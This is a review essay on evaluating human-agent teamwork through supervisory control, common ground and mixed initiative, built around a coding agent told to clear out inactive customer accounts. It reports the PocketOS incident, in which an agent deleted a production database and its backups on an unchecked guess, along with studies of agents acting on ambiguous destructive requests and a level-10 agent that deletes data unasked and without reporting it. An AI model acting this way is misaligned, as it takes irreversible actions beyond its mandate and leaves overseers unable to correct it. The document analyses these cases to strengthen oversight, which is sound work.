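# Supervisory control, common ground and mixed initiative as foundations for evaluating human-agent teamwork

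## Delegating work to machines

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Engineers have studied what happens when people delegate to machines for about sixty years. For most of that time, people gave machines instructions as coordinates, settings or lines of code. People can instruct AI agents in ordinary English, so an agent can now misunderstand an instruction in the ways a new colleague might.

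Three bodies of research, all older than these agents, are relevant to whether such a delegation goes well. Supervisory control comes from engineering and concerns people who direct and correct machines that do the detailed work. Research on common ground comes from the psychology of language and concerns how people establish that they mean the same thing. Mixed initiative comes from dialogue systems and interface design and concerns which party should act or speak next.

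### What passes from the person to the agent

Researchers do not agree on how to define an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and show that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a large language model directs its own steps and use of tools. For judging delegation, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal someone has given it. A tool is anything that lets the system read or change the world outside the conversation, such as a command line or a database connection. Under this definition, an AI system that deletes a file to meet a user's goal is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends deleting the file is not.

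*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent account of delegation to such systems. It defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets out roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and gives the parties some basis for trust. The paper stresses that this is more than dividing up a task. A program that splits a calculation across ten processors, for example, divides a task without giving anyone authority.

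Authority is permission to decide and act within some limit. Responsibility is the duty to see that the task is done properly, and accountability is having to answer for it if it is not. Human staff tend to take on all three together. Agents do not, because existing law does not hold an agent formally accountable for what it does, as *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A person who delegates to an agent therefore gives it authority, but responsibility for the result mostly remains with that person. This makes them the supervisor, even if they do not monitor the agent's work.

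A small problem with the DeepMind definition is that it covers only delegation done well, with clear boundaries and clear intent. A careless instruction would not count as intelligent delegation, even though it hands over authority just as effectively as a careful one. The plain definition at the start of this section covers both, and the framework's extra conditions then serve as a list of what an instruction may lack.

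Tomašev and colleagues also list task properties that should govern how a person delegates. The two most relevant here are verifiability, which is how easily someone can check the outcome, and reversibility, which is how far anyone can undo the effects. They give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task. They separate atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break down the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. They also borrow two ideas from the study of human organisations. An authority gradient is a gap in experience or standing wide enough to hinder communication, with the senior party assuming the junior party knows things it does not, and the junior party not speaking up. A zone of indifference is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They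 say that in present AI systems this zone includes every request that does not trigger a safety rule.

A human-agent team is a person and one or more agents whose contributions to the same task depend on each other. Zou and colleagues define a human-agent system more loosely, as any framework in which people and agents interact to get tasks done, which would include almost any exchange with a chatbot. Dependence is worth keeping in the definition because it means an observer can't fully assess either party's work without looking at what the other did.

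### The inactive accounts

A developer at an online shop tells a coding agent to "clear out the inactive customer accounts", then goes back to another job. The agent has write access to the shop's live database.

"Inactive" could reasonably mean that the customer has not logged in for a year or has not bought anything for a year. "Clear out" may mean archiving the accounts, which is reversible, or deleting them, which in this example is permanent. The request could therefore be any of four different instructions. The developer has unknowingly left the agent to choose both the criterion and the operation, which makes this open-ended delegation even though it looks like a case for atomic execution.

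Suppose, for illustration, that 1,500 accounts have had no login for a year, 2,400 have had no purchase, and 1,100 have had neither. If the developer meant logins but the agent goes by purchases, it removes 1,300 accounts whose owners still log in and leaves 400 that should have been removed, perhaps belonging to customers on automatic renewal who never visit the site. If the agent archived the accounts, the developer can spend an afternoon restoring them and apologizing to their owners, but if it deleted them, those 1,300 customers are lost.

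On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its recent backups, in a single call to the firm's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane, whose customers lost reservations and could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026), when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test copy, and had not checked. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence about what caused that behaviour, but Jacobs also reports firmer facts about the surrounding systems. The provider's interface required no confirmation, the access token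 worked across environments, and the recent backups were on the same volume as the live data, so only a three-month-old copy survived.

One incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured the frequency with 69 operational tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each task had a fixed environment and one known safe action. The researchers changed only the wording of the request, using 32 versions that varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how uniquely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, with no human confirmation step.

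The agents acted in most runs, and the potential for damage had almost no effect on whether they did, with action rates of 65.5% on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. Depending on the combination, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Vagueness about the target caused most of these errors. When the request named a unique object, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now fairly old, so the rates probably do not carry over to the strongest current agents. For the inactive accounts, the pattern matters more than the exact rates, because "inactive" is a vague target on a live system.

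Confirmation prompts are an incomplete safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. Part of the reason must be that most requests are fine, but a developer who is busy with something else and has approved the last dozen prompts is unlikely to check the thirteenth carefully.

### Why success alone is not enough

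Even if the agent in the example had an excellent record on coding benchmarks, the developer could learn very little from it about this delegation. In a typical benchmark, the agent receives a complete specification that doesn't change, works alone, and is scored on the final state of the code. The test's designers have already decided what "inactive" means, and the score doesn't account for anyone's time.

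*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone and with a user on the same 101 command-line tasks. Agents working alone received the whole specification at the start. In the other condition, a scripted user released it in stages, made corrections, revised constraints, and granted or withheld permission for risky steps. Across eleven models, the average pass rates were nearly equal, at 47.4% alone and 46.8% with the user. But 17.9% of runs failed alone and passed with the user, while 18.5% did the reverse, so roughly two in five of the runs that passed alone failed with the user. Some of these changes would happen without a user, since an agent given the same task twice will sometimes pass once and fail once. The two conditions also differ in when the information arrives, not just in whether a user is present. Even with a generous allowance for both, an agent's result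 alone is a poor guide to its result on the same task with a user.

A solo score can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it counts a task as a failure even if the agent could complete it with a person. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the outcome and the collaboration separately, includes a rescue rate, which is the share of tasks the agent failed alone that it then completed with a person.

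Finishing the task with a user present does not establish good teamwork either. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 91.0% of the successful interactive runs failed at least one check on collaboration, such as getting authorisation or disclosing a risk. This high figure partly reflects the number of checks. A task has about sixteen on average, and an agent that passed each of sixteen independently with a probability of 0.86 would also fail at least one in about 91% of runs. A comparison between models provides stronger evidence. Under the agent program Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both had solo success rates of 52.5%, and their success rates with a user were one point apart, but their collaboration scores were 39.4 and 14.6. Under a different program, the same DeepSeek model scored 53.5. The scoring exaggerates such gaps, because a type of situation earns credit only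 if the agent handles it properly in at least three-quarters of the tasks where it arises. But such a large gap between models with equal solo success is hard to explain by scoring alone, and DeepSeek's higher score under the other program suggests that collaboration depends heavily on the software around the model.

All of this depends on simulated users who follow a script, and Zou and colleagues warn that such users often lack the variability of real ones. There is less evidence from real people. *Kolab* (2026) draws on 115 hours of screen recordings of 50 professionals working with agents on their own problems. When the researchers had current models predict how satisfied the professionals were with the collaboration, the predictions correlated weakly with the real ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for GPT-6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and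 0 means no relation. Measures of the collaboration itself are even newer. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) proposes four that researchers can compute from logs of analysts working with agents, but reports that their usefulness with real analysts is untested.

### Three older questions

Supervisory control dates from the 1960s. Engineers wanted to operate mechanical arms in places where people could not go, including the Moon, but found that a signal delay of even a couple of seconds made direct steering slow and clumsy. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan described an alternative in IEEE Spectrum (1967). The person sends a goal, a computer at the far end works out the movements, and the person watches and steps in when needed. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, places supervisory control at the opposite extreme from direct control, in which the operator commands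 each motion without automated help. The idea soon spread to the control rooms of industrial plants, where the main difficulty was the number of processes one operator had to watch rather than delay. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into separate functions. Evaluating a delegation as supervisory control means asking whether the person can direct the work and correct it in time.

Research on common ground took shape in the 1980s and began by asking how a speaker in ordinary conversation knows that the listener has understood. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark's publication page at Stanford University lists his papers on the problem from 1986 onwards. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. The pianists must play the same piece (coordination of content) and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume (coordination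 of process). Both kinds of coordination depend on common ground, the things that the pianists know or assume and take each other to know or assume as shared. Clark and Brennan say that people must update this common ground "moment by moment". Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two men who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. They may need several more messages, or a phone call, before either can treat the plan as settled. In delegation, the question is whether both parties mean the same thing and whether either has any evidence that they do.

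Mixed initiative entered computing in 1970 with programs for computer-assisted instruction (CAI). Conventional teaching programs used text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand, so the program asked and the student answered. Question-answering systems, by contrast, could only answer. In *AI in CAI*, Carbonell (1970) described SCHOLAR, a program that worked from a network of facts and could therefore both ask and answer questions, which he called a mixed-initiative dialogue. For delegation, the question is whether the right party acts or speaks next.

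None of these researchers had anything like the shop's agent in mind. A remote arm could not misread the word "inactive", Clark's speakers were both human, and SCHOLAR could not delete anything. That is a reason to use the three approaches together, and the example shows what each contributes. Suppose the developer meant "inactive" to refer to logins and wanted the accounts archived, but the agent takes it to mean no purchases and deletes all 2,400 accounts. It then reports "2,400 inactive accounts cleared" while the developer is still busy elsewhere.

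- **Supervisory control:** the developer had no point at which to inspect the selection and stop the deletion, and the first report came after the last moment when a correction could have helped. This would be a fault even if the agent had guessed correctly.
- **Common ground:** the two parties meant different things by "inactive" and "clear out", and nothing in the exchange exposed it. A stop button would not have cured this, because a developer who read "2,400 inactive accounts" beforehand could have understood it in their own sense and let it run.
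- **Mixed initiative:** the agent went ahead at the one point where the developer should have had the next word, since only the developer knew the answer and a question would have taken a minute. An agent that stopped to ask about each of the 2,400 accounts in turn would have got the initiative wrong as well.

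## Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the person's part as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Supervisory control lies between manual control and full automation, and is much like managing staff.

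Under manual control, a person's movements drive the machine, and its sensor readings come straight back to the person. Supervisory control puts a computer between them. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on a computer-controlled mechanical arm, Brooks and Sheridan explain that the operator usually sends a coded instruction, which a computer at the remote end interprets and carries out using its own sensors. The computer reports back only what the operator needs to know. In this sense, a developer who asks an agent to clear out the inactive accounts is supervising, while one who types a deletion query is controlling the database manually, because the query specifies every detail.

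Full automation needs no person during the task. For example, a nightly script that archives every account with no login for a year works as long as its programmers foresaw everything that matters. Sheridan argues for keeping a supervisor because engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and hope that a person will deal with the rest. Many arrangements lie between full manual control and full automation, and Sheridan and William Verplank ranked them on a ten-level scale in 1978.

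The name "supervisory control" comes from the comparison with managing people. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens supervisory control to working through "a talented assistant". The comparison has limits. The machine cannot answer for the result, and, as Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a remote robot usually starts with little or no context about which objects are which, so the operator has to touch or point to them first. Coding agents start with far more general knowledge than a robot arm of the 1980s, but they still lack local context, such as what this shop's staff mean by "inactive", which a human colleague would have picked up within a month.

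### The problem of delay

Suppose an operator on Earth steers a robot arm on the Moon and sees each movement on a screen three seconds later. The operator pushes, sees nothing happen and pushes further. By the time the movement appears on the screen, the arm has gone too far, and the correction overshoots in the same way. Sending contact forces back to the operator's steering hand makes the problem worse, because the delayed force destabilises the system.

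Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators hit on the same remedy without being told. They made a short movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy is safe but slow, and how slow is fairly predictable. In an earlier experiment with a simple handling task, Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, found that they could sometimes predict the time with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. The difficulty of the task determines how many corrections the operator needs, and each one costs a delay plus a reaction time. In outline,

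T = T₀ + N(d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, d is the delay and r is the operator's reaction time. For illustration, a task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs ten waits would take 20 + 10 × (3 + 0.2) = 52 seconds with a three-second delay.

Operators can do little to reduce d when the signal already travels at the speed of light, but they can cut N to one wait for the whole action by sending a goal instead of separate movements, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed. The computer next to the arm can make the small corrections because it receives the sensor readings almost at once. Engineers call this closing the loop locally, where a loop is the cycle of acting, measuring the result and correcting. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested a version in which the operator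 called up on-site control programs one after another. The results suggested an advantage when the task was hard to control directly. Sheridan adds that a local loop can help even without a delay, because avoiding a collision may require faster reactions than a distant operator has.

A coding agent has no comparable signal delay, but gaps in the developer's attention have much the same effect. If the developer looks at the agent once an hour, a correction can arrive an hour late. The agent's case is also worse in one respect, because the agent keeps working in the meantime, whereas Ferrell's operators held the arm still while they waited. Any check needed before the developer looks again must therefore be built into the agent or the software around it. The deletion at PocketOS took a single call, so even a developer watching the screen would probably have been too slow to stop it.

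### Five functions and the loops between them

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The list varies a little between his publications. *Automation* calls teaching "programming" and adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, while the 1979 report includes trusting the subordinate to do as directed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) uses the five-part version as the starting point for a study of coding agents.

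To plan, the developer has to understand the process and what the system can do, then settle the goal, the constraints and the overall approach. For the inactive accounts, this means finding out that the agent can write to the live database and that deletion is permanent, and deciding that accounts with no login for a year should be archived, whether or not they still make purchases. Teaching turns these decisions into instructions the machine can carry out. The developer might tell the agent to select the accounts by last login, show the count and twenty examples, and archive the accounts only after the developer confirms.

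Monitoring means observing the work and judging whether it is going as intended. A developer who had counted the accounts while planning would expect 1,500, so a selection of 2,400 would suggest that the agent had used purchases instead of accounts, though people may not notice such signs.

Intervening means revising the instructions or taking more direct control. On the arm that Brooks and Sheridan describe, the operator could pull on the control stick, press a stop button, or hit a red button that cut the power. Taking over was more complicated in one control mode, where the remote arm copied the position of an arm the operator held. After the computer had moved the remote arm, the two positions no longer matched. An immediate handover would have made the remote arm jump, so the system kept the mismatch at first and removed it gradually. Similarly, a developer who stops an agent halfway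 has to find out what it has already done before typing new instructions. For example, it may have archived 900 accounts and left 600.

Learning means reviewing what happened to plan better. The developer might conclude that "inactive" needs a written definition, and that the agent should not have permission to delete customer records.

Two loops connect these functions. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. For example, the developer sees that the agent has selected 2,400 accounts and explains that "inactive" refers to logins, and the agent selects again. The outer loop runs from a finished job through learning to the next plan. The inner loop can correct the current job only if it finishes before the damage is done. In the original version of the example, the developer looked too late for that, so only the outer loop remained, and it could help only with the next job.

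### When supervision beat direct control

Sheridan and Verplank suggested that supervisory control should become faster than manual control as tasks become more complex. Giving instructions takes time, so it is quicker to do a simple task directly. If a task is complex enough, the time saved during execution should exceed the time spent on instruction. SUPERMAN, a system Thurston Brooks built at MIT for a master's thesis under Sheridan, gives some evidence on this.

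SUPERMAN linked a mechanical arm to a computer. The operator taught the system by moving the arm to a position, pressing a button to record that position, and adding commands with conditions. To remove a nut, for example, the program gripped it, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program released it, turned the hand back and repeated the cycle. The operator had to write this program only once, because its movements were defined relative to the hand's position when the program started. The computer also provided the kind of local check a busy supervisor needs, by monitoring the force on each joint and stopping the arm with an alarm if it hit something.

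In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan report 680 runs across six tasks typical of undersea work. The seven operators were Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice; four people with about 20 hours of training each; and two with three hours each. They worked through one or two camera views. The experiments compared supervisory control with four manual methods. In two, the remote arm copied the position of an arm that the operator moved, one with force feedback, which lets the operator feel resistance, and one without. In the other two, the operator set the arm's speed with a joystick or switches. There was no signal delay, so manual control had the best possible conditions.

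| Task | Operator's part under supervisory control | Manual methods that were slower |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool | Press a button | All except the copying arm with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Press a button | All except the copying arm with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Place the hand on the nut and start the program | All except the copying arm with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Grasp each block and press the button for its bucket | Joystick and switches |
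| Open or close a valve | Place the hand on the valve and start the program | All four with one view; only the more complex methods with two |
| Dig up simulated soil | Position the shovel for each scoop and start the program | Joystick and switches |

Brooks and Sheridan split the total time into the person's time to set up the task and the computer's time to perform it, which makes sense of the pattern. The computer took about the same time whichever manual method the person used for set-up. The gains were largest for fetching and returning tools, where set-up took a single button press. Sorting needed thirteen separate set-ups for thirteen short movements, which left little time for the computer to save. Similarly, a developer who has to specify thirteen small edits one by one may do better to make them by hand.

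Supervisory control also produced fewer errors in nearly every comparison, but it introduced one new kind. In the sorting task, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm put the block in the wrong bucket. The arm had correctly carried out a wrong instruction, just as a query can run correctly and still archive the wrong customers.

The untrained people gained more from supervisory control than the trained ones. Brooks and Sheridan attributed the faster times of the copying arm with force feedback to the computer's calculation overhead and rigid paths, compared with people's fluid, adaptive movements. They saw no theoretical reason for the arm to be faster, since a computer could in principle reproduce the operator's best movements. They also noticed that people complained of fatigue and boredom in the manual runs but not in the supervisory ones, though they had not set out to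 measure this.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers ran no significance tests, and only one person did the valve and digging tasks. For the nut and the valve, they calculated the supervisory times by adding the computer's constant time to the time people took to locate the object by hand. The most important omission for judging delegation is the time taken to write the programs. For example, if a program took 30 minutes to write and saved 20 seconds per use, it would take 90 uses to recover the writing time. The results show that a prepared supervisory system could be faster than most manual control even without a delay, but they do not test Sheridan and Verplank's claim about instruction and execution combined. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, another preliminary evaluation, also reports shorter completion times under supervisory control than under manual control.

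### How developers supervise coding agents

Park and colleagues asked whether Sheridan's five functions still describe the work when the machine is a coding agent. They observed 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience, who brought tasks from their own projects and used their usual agents. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the developers worked for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers built a first version of their framework from eight sessions and revised it against the other eleven, removing one stage and adding a loop. The final framework has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

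Planning now includes the first round of teaching. Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands, but these developers wrote the plan in ordinary language and the agent acted on it directly. One said "the planning itself was the teaching". This saves a step but probably removes a safeguard, because SUPERMAN's operator had to give a position or distance for each arm movement and a force for each grip, whereas an agent will accept a term like "inactive" without a definition. Some developers restored a check by having an agent criticise the plan, or question them about it, before any work began.

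Waiting became a separate stage because developers often left the agent running and did something else. One developer sometimes watched YouTube, and some started another agent on a different task, which raises the question of how many agents one person can manage. Developers might switch between watching the agent and waiting several times in one run.

Sheridan counted checking results as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage, review, which began once the agent had finished. They read the changes, ran tests and tried the new feature. This works well for most code, because a developer can discard a bad change before it reaches anyone. Review comes too late for an irreversible action on a live database, so the developer has to check the action the agent has selected before the agent carries it out.

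After a review, the developer could intervene by teaching the agent or fixing the result manually. Teaching meant prompting the agent again with a correction or a missing detail, after which the developer returned to monitoring or waiting. Developers usually made manual fixes because they were quicker, and then reviewed the result again. If monitoring revealed a fundamental problem, the developer stopped the agent and went back to planning.

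In Sheridan's scheme, learning improves the supervisor's understanding. Learning became updating assets, an optional stage in which developers write what they have learned into instruction files, project documents and other material that later guides the agent. A line in a project file defining "inactive" as no login for a year could prevent the same mistake even if the developer forgets the incident, provided the agent follows it.

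Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments from May to August 2026. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they found 1,114 relevant passages, including 366 about review, 230 about updating assets, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. These counts reflect what developers discuss rather than how they spend their time. They are also weak evidence that the seven stages are complete, because the researchers had used a language model to find passages matching those stages and kept the threads with the most matches.

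The threads are more useful for showing how developers cope. Many put more effort into the plan, for example by listing the files an agent may change and defining in advance what counts as done. Others used more agents to supervise, most often by having one agent review another's work. Some also used hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at set points. One developer contrasted hooks with written guidance, which an agent can stop following without warning as its context fills up. Another had a hook run the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent learned of a failure before building on it. This is a local loop, like SUPERMAN's force limits. For the customer accounts, a hook could block any deletion that affects more than a handful of rows until the developer approves it.

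Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams. Participants were told they did not have to follow it, but it could easily have influenced the drawings. The stages that match Sheridan's are therefore less convincing than those that depart from it, such as waiting and review, which his scheme lacked as separate stages. The tasks were also short, and developers who know they are being watched probably monitor more closely than usual. The framework describes what developers do, but the study had no evidence about which practices work better, so an evaluator cannot mark someone down merely for skipping a stage.

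### What an evaluator can record

Sheridan argued in *Automation* that researchers should record what people do over a whole day rather than what they say they do. This is fairly practical with coding agents, because the software can log every prompt, command and file change. Screen recordings can supply some of what the logs miss, such as whether the developer had the agent's output open.

| Function | What to record | For the inactive accounts |
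|---|---|---|
| Plan | Time before handing over; revisions to the plan | Whether the request defines "inactive" and rules out deletion |
| Teach | Number of corrective prompts; whether each adds something new | How often the developer has to explain that logins are what count |
| Monitor | Time spent watching, waiting and reviewing; longest gap between looks | Whether the developer sees the selection before the agent acts on it |
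| Intervene | Stops, returns to planning, manual takeovers; time needed to regain control | How long it takes to find out which accounts the agent has already changed |
| Learn | Changes to instruction files, tests and hooks; corrections that recur in later jobs | Whether the next clean-up begins with the right definition |

These records are ambiguous. A developer may return to planning because the first plan was poor or because they caught a problem early. A run may have no interventions because the agent did everything right or because nobody was watching. The evaluator can only distinguish these cases by also checking the result and noting what the developer could have seen at each point.

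The evaluator also has to decide when to stop counting the developer's time. Suppose one developer spends a minute on the request, and the agent archives the wrong accounts, which take four hours to restore. Another spends ten minutes planning and five checking the selection, and the agent archives the right accounts. If counting stops when the agent reports that it has finished, the first developer spent 1 minute and the second 15. If repairs are included, the first spent 241 minutes and the second still spent 15. Even with repairs included, the quick request would take less time on average, but only if the agent picked the wrong accounts in fewer than about 6% of such jobs, assuming that the careful approach never fails.

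## Levels of automation

A level of automation is a position on a scale of how a person and a machine divide a decision or an action. A developer who approves each query before it runs has much more control than one who first hears about the work when it is finished, though both are supervising. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms.

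| Level | Who does what | For the inactive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and gives the computer a finished instruction | The developer writes the query and the database runs it |
| 2 | The computer lists options | The agent lists possible meanings of "inactive" and ways to clear the accounts |
| 3 | The computer lists options and recommends one | The agent also recommends archiving accounts with no login for a year |
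| 4 | The computer picks one action, and the person decides whether to do it | The agent writes one query, which the developer may or may not run |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The agent asks "Archive 1,500 accounts?" and waits |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The agent announces that it will archive the accounts in 30 minutes |
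| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The agent reports "2,400 inactive accounts cleared" |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The developer learns of the deletion by asking |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The agent mentions the deletion if it judges that the developer should know |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The agent deletes old accounts that nobody mentioned, and may not report it |

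The machine first acts without approval at level 6, and the person loses the veto at level 7. In practice the two levels can be hard to tell apart, because silence counts as consent at level 6. If a developer is in a two-hour meeting, a 30-minute warning gives them no more control than a report afterwards.

Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power to act and differ only in what it tells the person. The scale therefore combines control and information in one ranking, and some agents don't fit on it. For example, an agent that starts jobs nobody asked for but always reports them in full has the initiative of level 10 and the reporting of level 7.

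Researchers still use Sheridan and Verplank's scale as a reference point. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels from four kinds of authority and relates each level to a range on the scale.

### Four stages of one job

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

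If the agent in the example has to consult the developer before it changes anything, it might get the scores below. These are illustrative, and the ten levels fit the first two stages only loosely because the levels describe decisions and actions.

| Stage | What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Chooses which tables to read, and shows its queries if asked | 8 |
| Analysing it | Counts 2,400 accounts as inactive by purchases, and explains the criterion if asked | 8 |
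| Deciding | Offers archiving and deletion, and recommends archiving | 3 |
| Acting | Archives the accounts once the developer approves | 5 |

The developer has firm control over whether accounts are archived or deleted, but almost none over which accounts are selected. If the developer meant logins, the mistake happens during analysis, two stages before the approval. The four scores average 6, which doesn't describe any of the stages. Averaging is also wrong in principle because the levels are ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7.

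The stage at which a machine takes over can also affect how well people cope when it fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The researchers divided the work slightly differently, into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. People benefited most when the computer took over implementation, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been implementing actions themselves were worse at recovering. This is modest evidence from a laboratory task, but it suggests that an evaluator should judge a level by how well people recover from failures as well as by how well it works under normal conditions.

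### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role rather than the machine's.

An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant lets the agent lead but gives it feedback, preferences and general direction, usually through messages. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs something, such as a password or permission for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

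In the inactive accounts example, an agent that treats the developer as a consultant asks what "inactive" should mean. An agent that treats the developer as an approver has already decided to judge inactivity by purchases and asks only whether to go ahead, so the misunderstanding stays hidden. Comparing scales requires care because role names can differ in meaning. Lassiter and Bent compare one scale in which "consultant" means the user with another in which it means the AI.

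Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools, environment and request, could behave at each level. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The argument works best for restricting a strong agent, because letting a weak agent attempt a hard job alone does not make it able to finish.

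Their proposed test of autonomy makes the level depend on capability again. In an assisted evaluation, the agent first tries the tasks alone, and the user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The evaluator then assigns a level based on how much involvement was needed. An agent that needs help because it is weak could receive the same level as one whose developers told it to wait for permission. The test is still a useful measure of how much help an agent needs, but the evaluator would have to read the logs to find out why.

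### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a procedure for ExxonMobil. Each agent gets one rating from 1 to 5 for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers rate the capability first, which sets an upper limit on the permission. They then lower the permission if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the agent needs a redesign. The paper compares this to employment, where someone may be fully able to do a task and still need a manager's approval.

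Advanced coding agents get a capability rating of 4 in this framework. At permission level 4, people set the goals and limits but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At permission level 3, the agent's actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard. The shop could therefore limit an agent with a capability rating of 4 to permission level 3, where it could archive accounts by itself but would need approval to delete them. Higher permission levels do not always allow more autonomy, since an agent at level 1 carries out small tasks on command but an agent at level 2 may only advise.

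Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat permission as a question of which tools and data an agent can use. They use "agency" for what an agent can perceive and affect, and rank it from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access, to changes that are hard to undo. They point out that whether an action can be reversed does not depend on who authorises it. For example, the developer's approval does not make a deletion easier to undo. Removing the agent's ability to delete protects the accounts even if the developer approves everything.

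An evaluator also has to check that the agent's written permissions match what the software allows. At PocketOS, the access token worked across environments, so a policy limiting the agent to the test copy would not have changed what it could delete.

### The case against levels

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy, arguing that they draw attention to the computer instead of to its collaboration with the operator. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made a broader attack in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Their case against levels rests on three premises, some more damaging than others.

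**Automation changes the work people do.** When an agent selects the accounts, the developer no longer writes the query but has to define "inactive", check a sample, and know how to restore accounts if the selection is wrong. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, add that automation changes the feedback people receive, and that their role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful. A scale of who does what suggests instead that a fixed amount of work moves from the person to the machine. The premise that automation changes the work is sound, but supporters of levels accept it too. Parasuraman and colleagues make the same point in the summary of their model, as a reason for choosing levels carefully.

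**Levels don't show how the parties depend on each other.** The agent needs the developer to say what "inactive" means, and the developer needs the agent to show which accounts it has selected. If one agent shows the criterion, the count and twenty sample accounts when it asks for approval, and another asks only "Proceed?", both are at level 5, but the developer can catch a wrong criterion only with the first. This objection is more serious because splitting the job into four stages doesn't resolve it. Bradshaw also helped develop coactive design, a method that starts from these dependencies instead of levels.

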